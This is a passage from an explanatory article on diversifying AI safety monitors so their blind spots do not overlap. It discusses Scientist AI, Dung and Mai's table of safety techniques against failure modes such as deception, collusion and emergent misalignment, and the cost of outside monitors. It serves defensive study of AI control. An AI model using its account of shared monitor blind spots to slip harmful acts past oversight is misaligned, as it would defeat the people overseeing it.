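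For work that only a capable general-purpose model can follow, an operator might try to get variety by giving existing models different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking for metaphors on 12 topics under different prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the extra variety may have been in wording. Prompts are easy enough to change that they are worth testing on monitors, but the test should count how many previously missed acts the monitors catch, not how varied their explanations sound.

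Changing the model's architecture is a larger step. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token directly with earlier ones. Mamba, an alternative, keeps a running summary of them instead. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues concluded that using Mamba may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and refine many positions at once over several steps, whereas most models write one token after another. This could change which mistakes they make while writing, but it is less clear why it would change what they overlook while reading, especially if they share training text and a transformer architecture with other models. The benchmark studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues give no separate figure for diffusion models, so an operator would have to measure how strongly a diffusion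 monitor's errors correlate with those of the model it checks.

Training models on separate data may not make them fail differently, because different collections of similar material can produce similar models. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which researchers used a simple connecting layer to join part of a vision model trained on pictures of objects to part of another trained on pictures of places. The combined model performed well. In later work, an encoder trained on one language worked with a decoder trained on another.

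Two models trained on different halves of the public internet might therefore have much the same blind spots. Huh and colleagues say that models cannot fully converge if they have access to fundamentally different information. For a code monitor, that information could be private records of security incidents or recordings of what programs did when attacked. The monitor might then learn that default keys lead to break-ins, which it would not learn from the templates alone.

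The most ambitious alternative is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which Bengio's non-profit organisation LawZero is developing. It is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the evidence. Another part answers questions by weighing the theories according to how probable they are:

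probability of harm = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of harm if it is true)

Suppose an agent adds an oddly named variable to a login service. The theory that this is harmless has a 90% probability, and the theory that the name marks a backdoor has a 10% probability. The chance of harm is 1% under the first theory and 60% under the second, so the overall probability of harm is 0.9% + 6%, or 6.9%. A monitor that used only the most likely theory would report 1% and might let the change through.

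Developers could use such a system as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Its main advantage would be that it has no goals and therefore no reason to deceive its operators or collude. It could still have ordinary blind spots. If its training data never connect default keys with break-ins, it may not generate the theory that the key is dangerous, and weighing the other theories correctly will not help.

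Dung and Mai expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. They also say researchers need to find out whether the method can work with current training. The method's design gives a reason to hope for independent errors, but researchers can measure the actual correlation only by running these systems and frontier monitors on the same harmful acts.

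### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined how far AI safety techniques share the same weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then assessed each technique against each condition.

Three of the seven techniques fit easily into current training: training a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, and on a weaker supervisor's labels. The other four are AI debate, representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In AI debate, two systems argue before a judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, uses the results to train a stronger one, and repeats the process.

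In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition:

| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
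| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The safety tax is the money, speed or capability given up to make a system safe, and a technique fails in practice if nobody will accept that loss. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Evaluation is hard when judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it. Generalisation is dangerous when a model that behaved well in training behaves badly in new situations.

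The techniques that fit easily into current training share five weaknesses, so combining them all protects much less than the number of techniques suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses, but both have a high safety tax. Representation engineering is an important exception. The table lists only two weaknesses for it, and the safety tax is not one of them, although Dung and Mai elsewhere describe that tax as moderate. Like an activation probe, it works on the model's internals, so a developer may be able to get some real difference in how systems fail without building a new kind of AI.

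The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, not experimental results, and they call these judgements highly exploratory and uncertain. The table conflicts with their text in places. They write that the AI systems used in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as safe from both. Based on the text, the technique has four weaknesses instead of the two shown in the table. The text also counts rapid progress as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as "unclear".

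Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, which they regard as promising because it differs from all seven techniques they cover. Their results therefore don't show which monitors miss the same acts. Even among the seven techniques, a shared weakness doesn't imply correlated errors, because two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different deceptive models.

### Who would pay for difference

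Dung and Mai doubt that private developers will accept a high safety tax, because one that did could fall behind its competitors. A different monitor costs far less than a different kind of AI. If a second monitor needed as much computing power as OpenAI's existing monitoring, using it to read all traffic would raise the overhead from 20 to 40 per cent, but using it on a random 5 per cent sample would add only one percentage point. Such a sample could be enough to show how often the new monitor flags something that the existing ones passed.

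Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for developers. An agent's transcripts can contain unreleased code, customers' data and details of the model itself, and the most capable outside monitors belong to direct competitors. A developer can avoid sending transcripts to a competitor by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but that monitor may be less capable.

Developers also tend to buy the best model available. If they compare monitors one at a time and choose the most accurate, they will often choose the one most like what they already have. Suppliers then have little reason to offer anything different. Developers could instead score each candidate only on harmful acts that their current monitors miss. A different name or method does not guarantee different failures. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.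 Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the two methods turned out to work similarly.

An outside evaluator has more reason to look for misses, because its job is to find faults in the monitoring. If it works inside the company, it can run its own monitor on the developer's machines without taking any transcripts away. METR and Redwood Research found unreviewed traffic at OpenAI through this kind of access. But the developer decides what such evaluators may examine and publish. And if every developer relied on the same evaluator's monitor, a single blind spot could cause a new common-mode failure across the industry.

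Governments could pay for monitors that no developer has a commercial reason to build. Dung and Mai argue that publicly funded projects would be better placed to develop techniques with a high safety tax, because they do not face the same competition. They also recommend keeping alternative techniques in reserve in case the usual ones stop working. But public funders can also be drawn to frontier models, as ARIA was when it dropped the machine-learning part of its programme.

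A publicly funded monitor would not need to match frontier models, because even a much weaker monitor can be a useful addition if its misses are unrelated to the existing monitor's. Testing whether they are unrelated is difficult, because developers have little incentive to share examples of their own systems' misconduct, and published examples can end up in every developer's training data. A government could require developers to contribute such examples to a secret test set, and let evaluators use it to find which monitors miss the same acts.
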